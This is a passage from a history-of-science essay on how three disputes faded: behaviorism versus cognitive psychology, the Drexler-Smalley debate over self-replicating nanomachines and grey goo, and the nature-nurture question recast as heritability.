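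Textbooks made the outcome look much clearer than it was. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, examined 48 introductory textbooks published between 1948 and 2004. The textbooks repeated several errors, including the claims that the latent learning experiments had proved reward unnecessary for learning and that no behavioral theory could explain the results.

The latent learning dispute ended mostly through exhaustion. Hull died in 1952 and Tolman in 1959, and by then each side had an answer to the other's experiments. More maze studies could add results, but neither theory made predictions definite enough for another result to refute it.

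A related dispute had a clearer outcome. In 1946 Tolman's laboratory tested whether rats more naturally learn a place or a movement, using a plus-shaped maze. Some rats always found food in the same arm, so they had to turn left from one starting point and right from the opposite one. Others always found it by turning the same way, which led them to different arms. The first group learned much faster. But when Hugh Blodgett and Kenneth McCutchan used a plainer room with a single landmark, most of their rats relied on the turn.

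Goodman describes about a decade of conflicting results. Rats tended to learn places when the room had plenty of landmarks, and turns when it had few. With long training they often switched from the place to the turn. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle concluded that rats are by nature neither place learners nor turn learners, and that further attempts to prove otherwise would be fruitless. Few such attempts followed. Restle had shown that the question rested on a false assumption, so it was dissolved in a way that the question of latent learning was not.

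### What the famous refutations hit

Historians name several causes for the turn to cognitive psychology, including the computer, new work in linguistics and the decline of logical positivism, a philosophy that had encouraged behaviorists to define every term by observations. They also cite a few papers that supposedly refuted behaviorism.

In 1951 Karl Lashley, a neuropsychologist who had once worked with Watson, attacked the idea that a skilled action is a chain in which the sensation of each movement triggers the next. A musician's fingers can make sixteen strokes a second in a changing order. That leaves about 60 milliseconds between strokes, too little time for feedback from one to trigger the next. People also swap sounds between words, which suggests they have prepared the later word before they say the earlier one. Lashley's argument was a serious problem for Watson and Hull, and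 for Skinner where he analyzed sequences as chains. It did not affect the rule about public evidence, since anyone can time a pianist or record a slip of the tongue.

The linguist Noam Chomsky had a broader target, Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957), which proposed that people learn to speak as they learn other behavior, through the consequences of what they say. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky (1959) objected that "stimulus" and "reinforcement" have clear meanings when a rat presses a lever but lose them in a conversation. A person looking at a painting may say "Dutch", and Skinner would attribute the remark to subtle properties of the picture. But the person might just as well have said that it hung too low or clashed with the wallpaper. If psychologists can identify the stimulus only after hearing the remark, they can't use it to predict the remark. Chomsky also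 pointed out that children quickly come to understand sentences they have never heard, so a theory of language has to include what the child contributes to learning it.

Skinner did not answer Chomsky. In a lecture quoted with the B. F. Skinner Foundation's extended edition of *Verbal Behavior*, he recalled reading half a dozen pages, deciding that Chomsky had missed the point, and stopping. The foundation also quotes him later admitting that he had probably been "shirking a responsibility". MacCorquodale, who had complained about Tolman's metaphors, replied for him in 1970. He argued that Skinner had offered a hypothesis, which no experiment had shown to be false, and that Chomsky had attacked doctrines Skinner did not hold, such as the view that a reward must reduce a drive.

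MacCorquodale was right that Chomsky had mixed up different behaviorists. Chomsky had said in 1967 that he meant to criticize behaviorist speculation about higher mental processes in general, and that he chose Skinner's book because it was the most careful example. MacCorquodale's defense of Skinner's hypothesis is weaker. Nobody had refuted the hypothesis, but that is weak support if its terms are too loose to test. Chomsky's criticism was strongest against Skinner's extension of laboratory terms to human speech, and it did not undermine the laboratory findings on animals.

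Language models have revived part of this argument. In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that the models' command of grammar undermines Chomsky's case for innate linguistic principles. Chomsky and others had said that such models would learn languages impossible for humans as easily as real ones, so linguists could learn nothing about human language from them. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this by training small models on artificial languages with very unnatural rules, and found that the models learned them less efficiently than English. Neither Piantadosi's argument nor this experiment gives Skinner's account much support, because the models acquire most of their grammar by predicting the next word in a text, not from a listener's response, and are trained on far more words than any child hears.

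John Garcia and Robert Koelling tested a different assumption in 1966, that an animal can link any signal with any consequence about equally well. They gave rats flavored water from a spout that set off a light and a click at each lick. They made some of the rats ill with radiation or a toxic salt and gave others electric shocks. The rats that had been ill later avoided the flavor but not the light and click, while the shocked rats did the opposite. Rats evidently come prepared to connect taste with illness, so a general law of learning could not treat all signals alike. But the experiment is itself a study of conditioning, and it can be described without mentioning the rat's mind.

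Keller and Marian Breland, who had studied with Skinner, ran a business training animals for shows and advertisements. In 1961 they described failures that reinforcement should have prevented. They rewarded a raccoon with food for putting coins in a box, but it kept rubbing the coins together, as raccoons do with food. Pigs that had learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" began dropping and rooting them along the way, even though this delayed their meal. The Brelands concluded that learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior. This was good evidence against the view that a trainer can ignore an animal's species. But reinforcement had first taught the animals to handle the coins, and the Brelands went on using it.

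Each of these papers forced behaviorists to give up or limit some claim about learning, but none showed that psychology must use mental states to explain behavior. Lashley and Chomsky came closest, by describing abilities that existing behaviorist explanations were plainly too simple to account for.

### Was there a revolution?

The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn described a scientific revolution as a field replacing its paradigm, or shared framework, with another after a crisis. Psychologists often apply this description to their own history. Leahey (1992) argues in *The Mythical Revolutions of American Psychology* that it fits neither the rise nor the fall of behaviorism, and that both were periods of rapid but continuous change.

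Leahey asks, among other things, whether there was an orthodoxy to overthrow and whether people at the time saw a sharp break. He finds no orthodoxy before behaviorism. William James relied on ordinary introspection, while Wilhelm Wundt rejected it in favor of controlled experiments. They also disagreed about whether to explain conscious events by laws of the mind or by the nervous system. Interest had begun to shift toward behavior by 1911, two years before Watson's manifesto.

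The same test raises doubts about the cognitive revolution. Hull, Tolman and Skinner did not share one theory that an opponent could overthrow. *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution* also points out that Hull and his followers had studied topics that cognitive psychologists later took over, including knowledge, purpose and new solutions to problems. Cognitive psychologists kept the behaviorists' demand for public evidence by measuring response times and errors, and some historians regard their field as a form of methodological behaviorism.

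Richard Robins, Samuel Gosling and Kenneth Craik tried to measure the change in 1999. According to Braat and colleagues, they searched four leading general journals for behaviorist terms such as "conditioning" and "reinforcement" and for cognitive terms such as "cognitive". They also examined dissertation subjects from 1967 to 1994 and counted how often the general journals cited each school's specialist journals. Behaviorism had declined, and cognitive psychology was still the most prominent school in the 1990s.

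Patrick Friman and colleagues had read the citation record differently in 1993, finding that citations to cognitive journals were rising but with no matching collapse in citations to behavioral ones. Both findings can be true because psychology was growing. If a field publishes 100 behaviorist papers out of 500 one year and 100 out of 2,000 in a later year, the behaviorist share falls from 20 percent to 5 percent with no drop in output.

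Keyword counts can also mislead because a paper can study conditioning without being behaviorist, and a behaviorist paper need not mention conditioning in its title. Braat and colleagues therefore used 119,278 articles published in American journals between 1920 and 1970 to map which authors psychologists tended to cite together. They conclude that the standard story needs revision and that asking whether behaviorism was "dominant" is misleading, because an author can be behaviorist in one respect and not in another.

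These studies make it unlikely that psychologists abandoned behaviorism suddenly and completely. The change could still have been important, since large numbers of researchers can move to a new approach gradually.

### Where the behaviorist theories went

Skinner's followers built a separate field, behavior analysis, with its own journals, conferences and training. It became especially strong in clinics and schools, where practitioners change what follows a behavior and record whether the behavior changes. Many behavior analysts never accepted that cognitive psychology had refuted anything they believed.

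The study of conditioning also continued, with better mathematics. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin found that an animal may learn nothing about a new signal if an old one already predicts what is coming. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this with a simple rule. Let *V* be the strength of the association between one signal and an outcome, and let Σ*V* be the total for all the signals present. On each trial *V* changes by

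Δ*V* = αβ(λ − Σ*V*)

where λ is the most association that the outcome can support, and α and β set the speed of learning. Take λ = 1 and αβ = 0.5. A light that comes before a shock gains 0.5 on the first trial, 0.25 on the second and 0.125 on the third, so its strength approaches 1. If the experimenter then adds a tone, the light already predicts the shock, the term in brackets is close to zero, and the tone gains almost nothing.

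The Rescorla-Wagner rule belongs to the behaviorist tradition of formulas for the strength of associations. But one of its terms measures the difference between what happens and what the animal has learned to expect, and "expectation" was Tolman's word. By 1972 a psychologist could use the idea of expectation without taking a side in the old dispute.

Computer scientists developed a related approach, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward which actions to take. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) use it to restate the dispute between Hull and Tolman. A *model-free* learner stores a value for each action based on past rewards, and this value is much like one of Hull's habits. A *model-based* learner stores what each action leads to and plans ahead, as Tolman thought his rats did.

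This shows why latent learning was a puzzle. A simple model-free learner starts with every value at zero. After each step, it adjusts the value of the place it just left toward the reward it received plus the value of the next place. After ten days in a maze without food, every value is still zero. The first meal changes only the value of the last place before the food. Each later run carries the change back one more place, so it takes about fourteen runs to pass through fourteen junctions. A model-based learner already knows how the junctions connect and can work out the whole route after one meal. This doesn't prove that the rats had maps, because some model-free methods pass values back much faster. But those methods also need a reward to pass back, and they can learn from food only about the routes the animal takes to reach it.

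Later experiments did not use a maze. Dolan and Dayan describe thirsty rats that learned to press a lever for either plain or salty water. When the experimenters later deprived both groups of salt and stopped delivering liquid, the rats that had worked for salty water pressed the lever more than the others. They had learned something about the salt before they needed it. Water rewarded both groups, so the result doesn't settle whether learning requires a reward, but a habit that stores only how rewarding the lever used to be cannot easily explain it.

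In another test, researchers spoil the food after training and then check whether the animal still works for it. Moderately trained rats respond less, which suggests that they act with the outcome in mind, but rats trained for a long time often carry on as before. Damage to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, keeps rats sensitive to the outcome even after long training, while damage to a neighboring part makes habits appear early. Tolman's and Hull's theories came to describe two ways of controlling behavior in the same animal, and researchers now ask when each one operates.

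Researchers have returned to latent learning as a test for computer models. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models it with a learner that stores which places tend to follow which, separately from where the reward is. The paper draws on an older experiment in which rats' behavior during unrewarded time in the maze affected how fast they learned once food appeared. Its introduction treats latent learning as showing that animals can learn a layout without tying places to rewards, which is close to the conclusion Hull's supporters resisted for years.

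## How the dispute over self-replicating nanomachines faded

The disputes over the ether and behaviorism were about how the world works, but the one over self-replicating nanomachines was about whether a technology nobody had built was possible, and whether it might one day destroy life on Earth. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler started the dispute with a book in 1986, and it attracted the most attention between 2000 and 2004. Most participants then stopped arguing, although nobody had shown whether such machines could exist.

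### What Drexler proposed

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build things by holding reactive molecules in the right position to bond. Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and rely on random collisions to bring them together, whereas an assembler would control where each reaction happens. Ribosomes in living cells do something similar when they make proteins by joining smaller molecules in a set order.

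One assembler would be of little use. Even if it placed a billion atoms a second, it would take 19 million years to place the 6 × 10²³ atoms in 12 grams of carbon:

(6 × 10²³) / 10⁹ = 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds ≈ 19 million years

But if the assembler first copies itself, and every copy does the same, there are 2ⁿ machines after *n* rounds. After 38 rounds there are about 275 billion, enough to finish the job in under 40 minutes.

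The same growth made assemblers dangerous. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two researchers who share Drexler's goal, quote the best-known warning from his book. Drexler wrote that artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this scenario "grey goo". If each round of copying took 1,000 seconds, 38 rounds would take less than eleven hours. Real replicators would slow down as they ran short of energy or materials, so the arithmetic shows only how quickly a small accident could grow.

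Drexler's later technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), described a desktop factory in which each machine does one specialized job. As Freitas and Merkle explain, no single machine in such a factory can copy itself, but all of them together can make the parts for another factory. Production could still grow exponentially without the risk that an escaped machine would multiply.

### How grey goo became a public fear

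Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought grey goo to a much larger audience with an essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. Markoff (2000) reported on the essay the day the issue went on sale and presented Joy as breaking with his industry's usual optimism.

Joy (2000) argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might let a small group cause a disaster with knowledge alone. Self-replication would then multiply the damage, because one robot could become many while a bomb explodes only once. Joy also warned about intelligent machines, and disputes about AI risk continued long after the one over nanomachines had faded.

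Drexler's supporters also took the danger seriously. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler cofounded to prepare for advanced technologies, completed safety guidelines for molecular nanotechnology in 1999 and 2000, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

The fear came at an awkward time for other researchers, because in 2000 the United States set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative to coordinate federal research. One of its leading proponents was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reports that Smalley believed talk of grey goo threatened public support for the whole field.

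### Fingers, enzymes and reactions

In September 2001 Smalley argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. A chemical reaction involves several neighboring atoms, so he thought an assembler would need several "fingers" to control them. The fingers would also be made of atoms, and too few fingers would fit into a space about a nanometer (a billionth of a meter) across. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also argued that the fingers would bond to the atoms they held and not release them, which he called the "sticky fingers" problem.

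Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it that December, followed by a response from Smalley, a second letter from Drexler and a final one from Smalley.

Drexler had the better of the argument about fingers. He said that his assemblers would position whole reactive molecules rather than pick up single atoms. The atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbors, so nothing else needs to hold them. Smalley welcomed the agreement that atom-by-atom fingers would never work, but claimed that larger building blocks would need even more fingers. His claim assumed that something must grip each atom separately, which Drexler had just denied.

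Drexler and Smalley misunderstood each other about enzymes. Drexler had written that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, do not need fingers. He meant this as a comparison, but Smalley took it as a description of the assembler's tools. Smalley objected that enzymes work only in water and cannot make silicon, steel or copper. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, because conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together. Smalley had accepted that enzyme-like tools could do precise chemistry, and the Foresight Institute later counted this as a concession. But he had accepted it only to argue that such tools could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology".

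Drexler and Smalley's real disagreement was over how many chemical reactions mechanical positioning can control. Smalley granted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one, because the right one requires many atoms to move in a coordinated way. Drexler said that engineers could change the positions, the molecules or the neighboring groups of atoms until they got the right product. He had calculated that well-chosen reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would be reliable. Neither could point to an experiment that settled the matter.

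Smalley also wrote that Drexler, by failing to provide a working strategy, had implicitly agreed that the idea could not work. This was a poor argument, because engineers often lack a plan for something that later proves possible. Drexler's answers to Smalley's practical questions also lacked detail. When Smalley asked how an assembler would detect errors and replace damaged parts, Drexler mentioned computers and redundancy and referred him to *Nanosystems*.

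Drexler and Smalley hardly discussed whether replicators could spread out of control. Drexler said that his factories would not use roaming, replicating robots, but Smalley still ended by attacking the "self-replicating mechanical nanobot", which he declared impossible and Drexler was no longer defending. Smalley had recently read 30 essays by Houston school students, nearly half of whom assumed that such robots were possible, and he accused Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children". Smalley died in 2005.

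### What officials studied instead

By then most people did not use "nanotechnology" to mean technology based on assemblers, as Drexler had in the 1980s. *A Matter of Size* (National Research Council, 2006) explains that the US government defined it mainly by size, as work on structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometers across, which could include a stain-resistant coating for trousers. Drexler started calling his own goal "molecular manufacturing".

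The broader definition suited chemists and materials scientists, who could get funding for work they already knew how to do. As a result, according to The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, many lawmakers believed they were paying for Drexler's vision, while Mark Modzelewski, who led a nanotechnology trade association, dismissed it as fantasy.

*Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), a joint report by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering, called for immediate research into the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment, and for rules to limit exposure. This was a sensible priority because companies were already making nanoparticles and toxicologists could test them on cells and animals, whereas nobody had an assembler to test. But testing nanoparticles for toxicity does not help to determine whether a self-replicating machine could run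 out of control.

Drexler himself played down grey goo that summer. He and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. Drexler still thought runaway replicators were possible in theory, though nobody could build them with the tools of the time. The center also pointed out that a runaway replicator would need five capabilities in one small package, including mobility. A factory machine does not need to move around, so grey goo was unlikely to arise by accident, though someone might still build it on purpose.

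Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to determine whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for manufacturing. The law requiring the review took effect on 3 December 2003, two days after *Chemical & Engineering News* published the exchange. Self-assembly differs from the process debated there because the molecules fall into a pattern without a machine to place them, as water molecules do when water freezes. The council's committee easily concluded that self-assembly could produce materials and simple devices. It then chose to consider Drexler's proposals as well.

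One difficulty the National Research Council raised was that errors accumulate as products become more complex. If each step fails with probability *p* and nothing corrects the errors, the chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With one error per million steps, a product that takes a million steps comes out perfect about 37 percent of the time, and one that takes a billion steps almost never does. Factories and living cells correct errors and discard bad parts, and Drexler's factories would have to do the same.

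The committee found that Drexler's calculations used accepted science, but that experiments had not yet demonstrated many of his key ideas. It concluded that the eventual range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared his work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of rocket travel, which engineers later proved right, and with studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations, and the Foresight Institute presented the report as a call for experiments. Neither Smalley's claim that assemblers were impossible nor Drexler's claim that they were feasible had been generally accepted.

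### What later experiments add

Chemists have since made many molecules with moving parts, and three chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. But *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) points out that a molecular motor is not necessarily an assembler, and that a factory does not have to be able to reproduce itself.

Experiments at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, bear more directly on the argument between Drexler and Smalley. Freitas and Merkle are among the company's researchers, and the Canadian government has helped fund the work. A scanning tunneling microscope normally examines a surface with a sharp tip whose atomic structure is hard to control. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed this arrangement by standing tall molecules on a surface and moving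 a flat silicon chip above them, so that each molecule could both image the chip and react with it. To remove a hydrogen atom from the chip, they stripped a protective iodine atom from one of the molecules, lowered the chip until the molecule bonded to the hydrogen, and pulled the chip away. This worked in 27 of 28 trials.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the same method to add carbon atoms in pairs. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to create a reactive spot. A carbon pair then bonded there as intended in 184 of 197 attempts. They also added second pairs to make four-carbon chains, and the least reliable step succeeded in 27 of 32 attempts.

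Preparing the surface made a large difference. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on bare silicon, the team deposited carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then redesigned the tool molecule to remove silicon, replacing a germanium atom with carbon and shortening the molecule's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials.

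These results support Drexler's claim that chemists can get the right reaction by changing the conditions. They also show that some precise reactions need neither water nor anything like an enzyme, since the experiments took place in a vacuum. Smalley's doubt about the number of usable reactions is harder to dismiss, because these three papers demonstrate only a few kinds.

The experiments are also a long way from manufacturing. The success rates for the four steps that produced a pattern of eight carbon atoms multiply to about 70 percent:

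0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84 ≈ 0.70

Even if each step had a 97 percent chance of success, a hundred steps would all succeed only about 5 percent of the time. The carbon experiments also ran at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and the researchers checked an image after each small movement. Automation may speed up such work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. But nobody has made an assembler that can build another assembler.

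### Baseless, premature or dropped?

Smalley's arguments don't establish that the fear of grey goo was baseless. His objection about fingers didn't apply to Drexler's design, and the Ottawa experiments weaken his objection about reactions. Bacteria also show that molecular machinery can copy itself. A better argument against the fear is that manufacturers would have no use for a replicator that lives in the wild, and that designing one would be much harder than designing a factory machine. This makes an accident unlikely, but it doesn't rule out someone building a replicator as a weapon.

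Another reading is that the fear was premature. In December 2003 the inventor Ray Kurzweil criticized Smalley's position and predicted that molecular assembly would help to fight poverty and disease by the 2020s (Kurzweil, 2003, *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*). By 2026 researchers were still placing a few atoms at a time. The National Research Council's conclusion fits this reading well. However, "premature" suggests that the fear will eventually be justified, and nobody has shown that either.

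The third reading, that researchers dropped the question for institutional reasons, best explains why the dispute faded when it did. No experiment between 2000 and 2006 showed that replicators were impossible. But Smalley and the nanotechnology industry had good reason to distance their field from grey goo to protect its reputation and funding, and Drexler wanted people to stop associating his factories with grey goo. Researchers also had a scientific reason to work on other things, since they could measure the toxicity of nanoparticles but had no way to test a replicator. It is hard to tell how much each motive mattered.

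The dispute ended mainly because people lost interest, while officials reframed the risks of nanotechnology as a question about particles. Researchers have since returned to the narrower question of whether machines can control chemical reactions by position, because they now have a way to study it experimentally. Interest in whether replicators could run wild has not revived to the same extent.

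## How nature versus nurture became a question about variance

The nature–nurture dispute is about how much people's traits come from heredity and how much from their upbringing and surroundings. People never lost interest in it, as they did in the dispute over nanomachines, but the question changed. At first people asked what makes someone clever, shy or tall, and scientists later came to ask how much of the variation in such traits across a population is associated with genetic differences.

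Francis Galton, an English scientist, popularized the phrase "nature and nurture" in 1874. By nature he meant everything people bring into the world with them, and by nurture every influence on them after birth. A year later he published a study of twins. Some pairs who were very alike as children had stayed alike even though their adult lives differed. Pairs who were unlike from the start had not grown more alike under the same upbringing. Galton concluded that nature is by far the stronger influence, as long as the differences in nurture are no larger than those usually found within one social rank in one country.

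With that condition, Galton was making a claim about a population. His contrast between nature and nurture also leads people to ask about a single person, such as whether Ann's genes or her upbringing made her tall. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (published in 1974 and again in 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why this question has no numerical answer. If two men lay bricks side by side, an observer can count each man's bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks doesn't measure who did more. Genes and food work together in the same way, so nobody can say how many centimeters of Ann's height came from each.

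It does make sense to ask why Ann is taller than her neighbors. If everyone in her town ate equally well, most of the differences in height would be associated with genetic differences, even though everyone needed food to grow. In 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher gave scientists a way to quantify such differences.

### What heritability measures

Fisher's measure of how much people differ was the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Let P be the trait, G the effect of a person's genes and E the effect of everything else, including chance and errors of measurement. Then

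*V*(P) = *V*(G) + *V*(E) + 2Cov(G, E) + *V*(G×E)

The covariance, Cov(G, E), is positive when people whose genes raise a trait also tend to live in surroundings that raise it. Children who take easily to reading, for example, may get more books. The interaction term, *V*(G×E), is above zero when the same change of environment affects people differently depending on their genes. A special diet begun soon after birth prevents most of the brain damage that people with the inherited disease phenylketonuria suffer on an ordinary diet, but it doesn't benefit people without the disease.

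Broad-sense heritability, *H*², is the genetic share of the variance. Narrow-sense heritability, *h*², counts only *V*(A), the part that comes from adding up the separate effects of genetic variants:

*H*² = *V*(G)/*V*(P)

*h*² = *V*(A)/*V*(P)

Heritability describes differences among people in a population, so a heritability of 0.5 for height does not mean that half of one person's height is genetic. Heritability also does not show whether a trait depends on genes. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that the number of fingers has a low heritability, even though genes build the human hand, because people who lack a finger have usually lost it in an accident.

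Before researchers could read DNA cheaply, they estimated heritability mainly from twins. Identical twins have almost exactly the same DNA, and fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Suppose that test scores correlate at 0.75 between identical twins and at 0.50 between fraternal twins. Let *A* be the share of variance due to additive genetic effects and *C* the share due to the environment that twins have in common:

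*A* + *C* = 0.75

½*A* + *C* = 0.50

Subtracting gives ½*A* = 0.25, so the heritability is 0.50 and the shared environment accounts for 0.25. The remaining 0.25 comes from experiences the twins do not share, from chance and from measurement error.

The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- Identical twins do not have more similar environments than fraternal twins, at least in ways that affect the trait.
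- Parents do not choose partners who resemble them in the trait.
- The effects of different genetic variants simply add up.
- Genes and environments neither covary nor interact.

Small violations can change the estimate substantially, because the method doubles the difference between the two correlations. If people treat identical twins more alike and this adds 0.10 to their correlation, the true heritability in the example is 2 × (0.65 − 0.50) = 0.30. Partner choice lowers the estimate instead. *Evidence of correlations between human partners based on systematic reviews and meta-analyses* (2023) reviews many traits in which partners resemble each other. Fraternal twins born to such partners will share more than half of the relevant variants, and if the true share is 60 percent, the heritability is 0.25/0.40, or about 0.63.

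A recent study of earnings shows how hard the assumption about environments is to check. *Genes may explain about a third of earnings differences* (Dolan, 2026) reports on 44,500 pairs of American twins. Same-sex twins often work for the same company, which may have inflated the estimate of genes' share. Identical twins are always the same sex, so a tie that is stronger in same-sex pairs, such as a shared employer, can look like an effect of genes.

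### Lewontin against Jensen

In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen used heritability to argue that the difference in average IQ scores between black and white Americans must be partly genetic. According to the neuroscientist Steven Rose's commentary on Lewontin's paper, Jensen put the heritability of IQ scores at about 80 percent and inferred that the difference was too large for environments alone to explain.

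Lewontin answered in 1970 with an example about corn. A farmer takes two handfuls of seed from the same genetically varied sack and plants them in separate plots. Every plant within a plot gets identical light, water and nutrients, so the height differences within that plot are all genetic and the heritability is 1. But one plot gets too little nitrogen and no zinc, so its plants are shorter on average, and this difference between the plots is entirely environmental. A heritability measured within groups, however high, therefore does not show why the groups differ.

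Jensen accepted that the inference was not a logical proof, and argued that it was still a good bet. Hereditarians, who think genes explain most of the important differences between people, have often repeated his reply. Suppose two groups differ by *d* standard deviations in a trait with heritability *h*². If the environments that matter between the groups are the same ones that matter within them, the groups' environments must differ by

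*d*/√(1 − *h*²)

standard deviations. With *d* = 1 and *h*² = 0.8, that is 2.2 standard deviations, which Jensen thought implausibly large. The alternative is an "X-factor" like the missing zinc, something that affects all the members of one group and none of the other. Hereditarians regarded that as contrived.

Jensen's bet was a poor one. The political scientist James Flynn found that young Dutch men's scores on one reasoning test rose by about 20 IQ points between 1952 and 1982, more than the gap of about 15 points that Jensen wanted to explain. The Dutch gene pool could not have changed that much in thirty years, so environments can produce large differences between groups even when a trait is highly heritable within each. Racial discrimination is also an obvious candidate for an influence that affects one group and not the other. And if the heritability is lower, the formula requires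 a smaller difference in environments: 1.2 standard deviations at *h*² = 0.3.

In his 1974 paper Lewontin went further and argued that the analysis of variance could not reveal causes even within a single group. One of his diagrams describes a case like the following, with a score for each combination of genotype and environment:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype A | 10 | 20 | 15 |
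| Genotype B | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Average | 15 | 15 | 15 |

If all four combinations are equally common, everyone is 5 points from the mean and the variance is 25. The two genotypes have the same average and so do the two environments, so *V*(G) and *V*(E) are both zero and all the variance comes from interaction. Heritability is therefore zero, even though changing a person's genotype while keeping the environment the same would change their score by 10 points.

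Now suppose that 90 percent of people with each genotype live in environment 1. Genotype A averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11, and genotype B averages 19. The genetic variance is now 16 out of 25, a heritability of 0.64, while *V*(E) is still zero. The genes work as they did before, and only the share of people in each environment has changed. Moving any individual to the other environment would still change that person's score by 10 points, but an analyst might conclude that environment hardly matters.

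The table also shows that Jensen was wrong to explain genetic variance as the variation that would remain if everyone had the same environment. The genetic variance in the original population is zero, but if everyone were in environment 1, a variance of 25 would remain, all of it genetic.

Lewontin thought geneticists should study the *norm of reaction*, the traits that each genotype would develop in each environment. Experimenters can measure it in fruit flies. In data he took from Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky, larvae with different chromosomes survived at different rates at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 degrees Celsius, and the chromosomes that did best at one temperature often did worse at another. Nobody can raise copies of one person in many environments, so researchers cannot measure norms of reaction for human intelligence. Jensen had drawn them anyway, as lines that never crossed,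 and Lewontin complained that Jensen had no evidence for them.

Many behavior geneticists reply that crossings as extreme as the one in the table are rare in human data, and that simple additive models usually fit well. Lewontin answered that a study covering a narrow range of environments will usually underestimate interaction. Both points are sound. An additive model that fits today's population can describe that population well but predict poorly what a new kind of school or diet would do. The shares of variance describe a population, not a mechanism, and the same limit applies when biologists divide evolutionary change between levels of selection.

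Taylor (2006) objects in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited* that Lewontin's examples blur the difference between effects, which the statistics estimate, and measurable factors such as a gene or a temperature. A plant breeder who learns that one variety outgrows another still has to find out which genes and which features of the soil are responsible.

### What the twin studies established

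Lewontin ended by suggesting that scientists stop looking for better ways to estimate "useless quantities", but they kept looking. In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined results from 2,748 publications on twins, spanning about fifty years and 17,804 traits. The average heritability was 49 percent. For 69 percent of the traits, the correlations fitted a model in which twins resemble each other only because of additive genetic effects.

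The psychologist Eric Turkheimer had already summed up the field in three "laws" in 2000: all human behavioral traits are heritable, growing up in the same family has a smaller effect than genes do, and a substantial part of the variation comes from neither genes nor families. He declared the nature–nurture debate over. His first law implies that genetic differences matter for every behavioral trait, but it tells us little about how they matter. Divorce and television watching are heritable too, and nobody expects to find genes for them.

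Some researchers hoped that studying interactions would reveal the mechanisms. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues followed 847 young New Zealanders and reported that stressful events led to depression more often in people with a short version of a gene that affects the brain chemical serotonin. Similar reports followed for other "candidate genes", which researchers chose because their biology seemed relevant. Most of these findings failed to replicate. In 2011 Laramie Duncan and a colleague found that 96 percent of first reports of such interactions were positive, but only 27 percent of replication attempts were. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 famous candidate genes for depression in samples of up to 443,264 people. As a group, these genes predicted depression no better than genes picked at random, whether or not the researchers took stress into account.

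That was a failure of a method that relied on small samples and guesses about single genes. It does not show that genes and environments never interact. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, one correspondent points to evidence of interactions for education, IQ and body mass index. He adds that twin studies count interactions between genes and the family environment as heritability. Identical twins who grow up together share both their genes and their home, so they also share the effects of any interaction between the two.

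### The heritability that went missing

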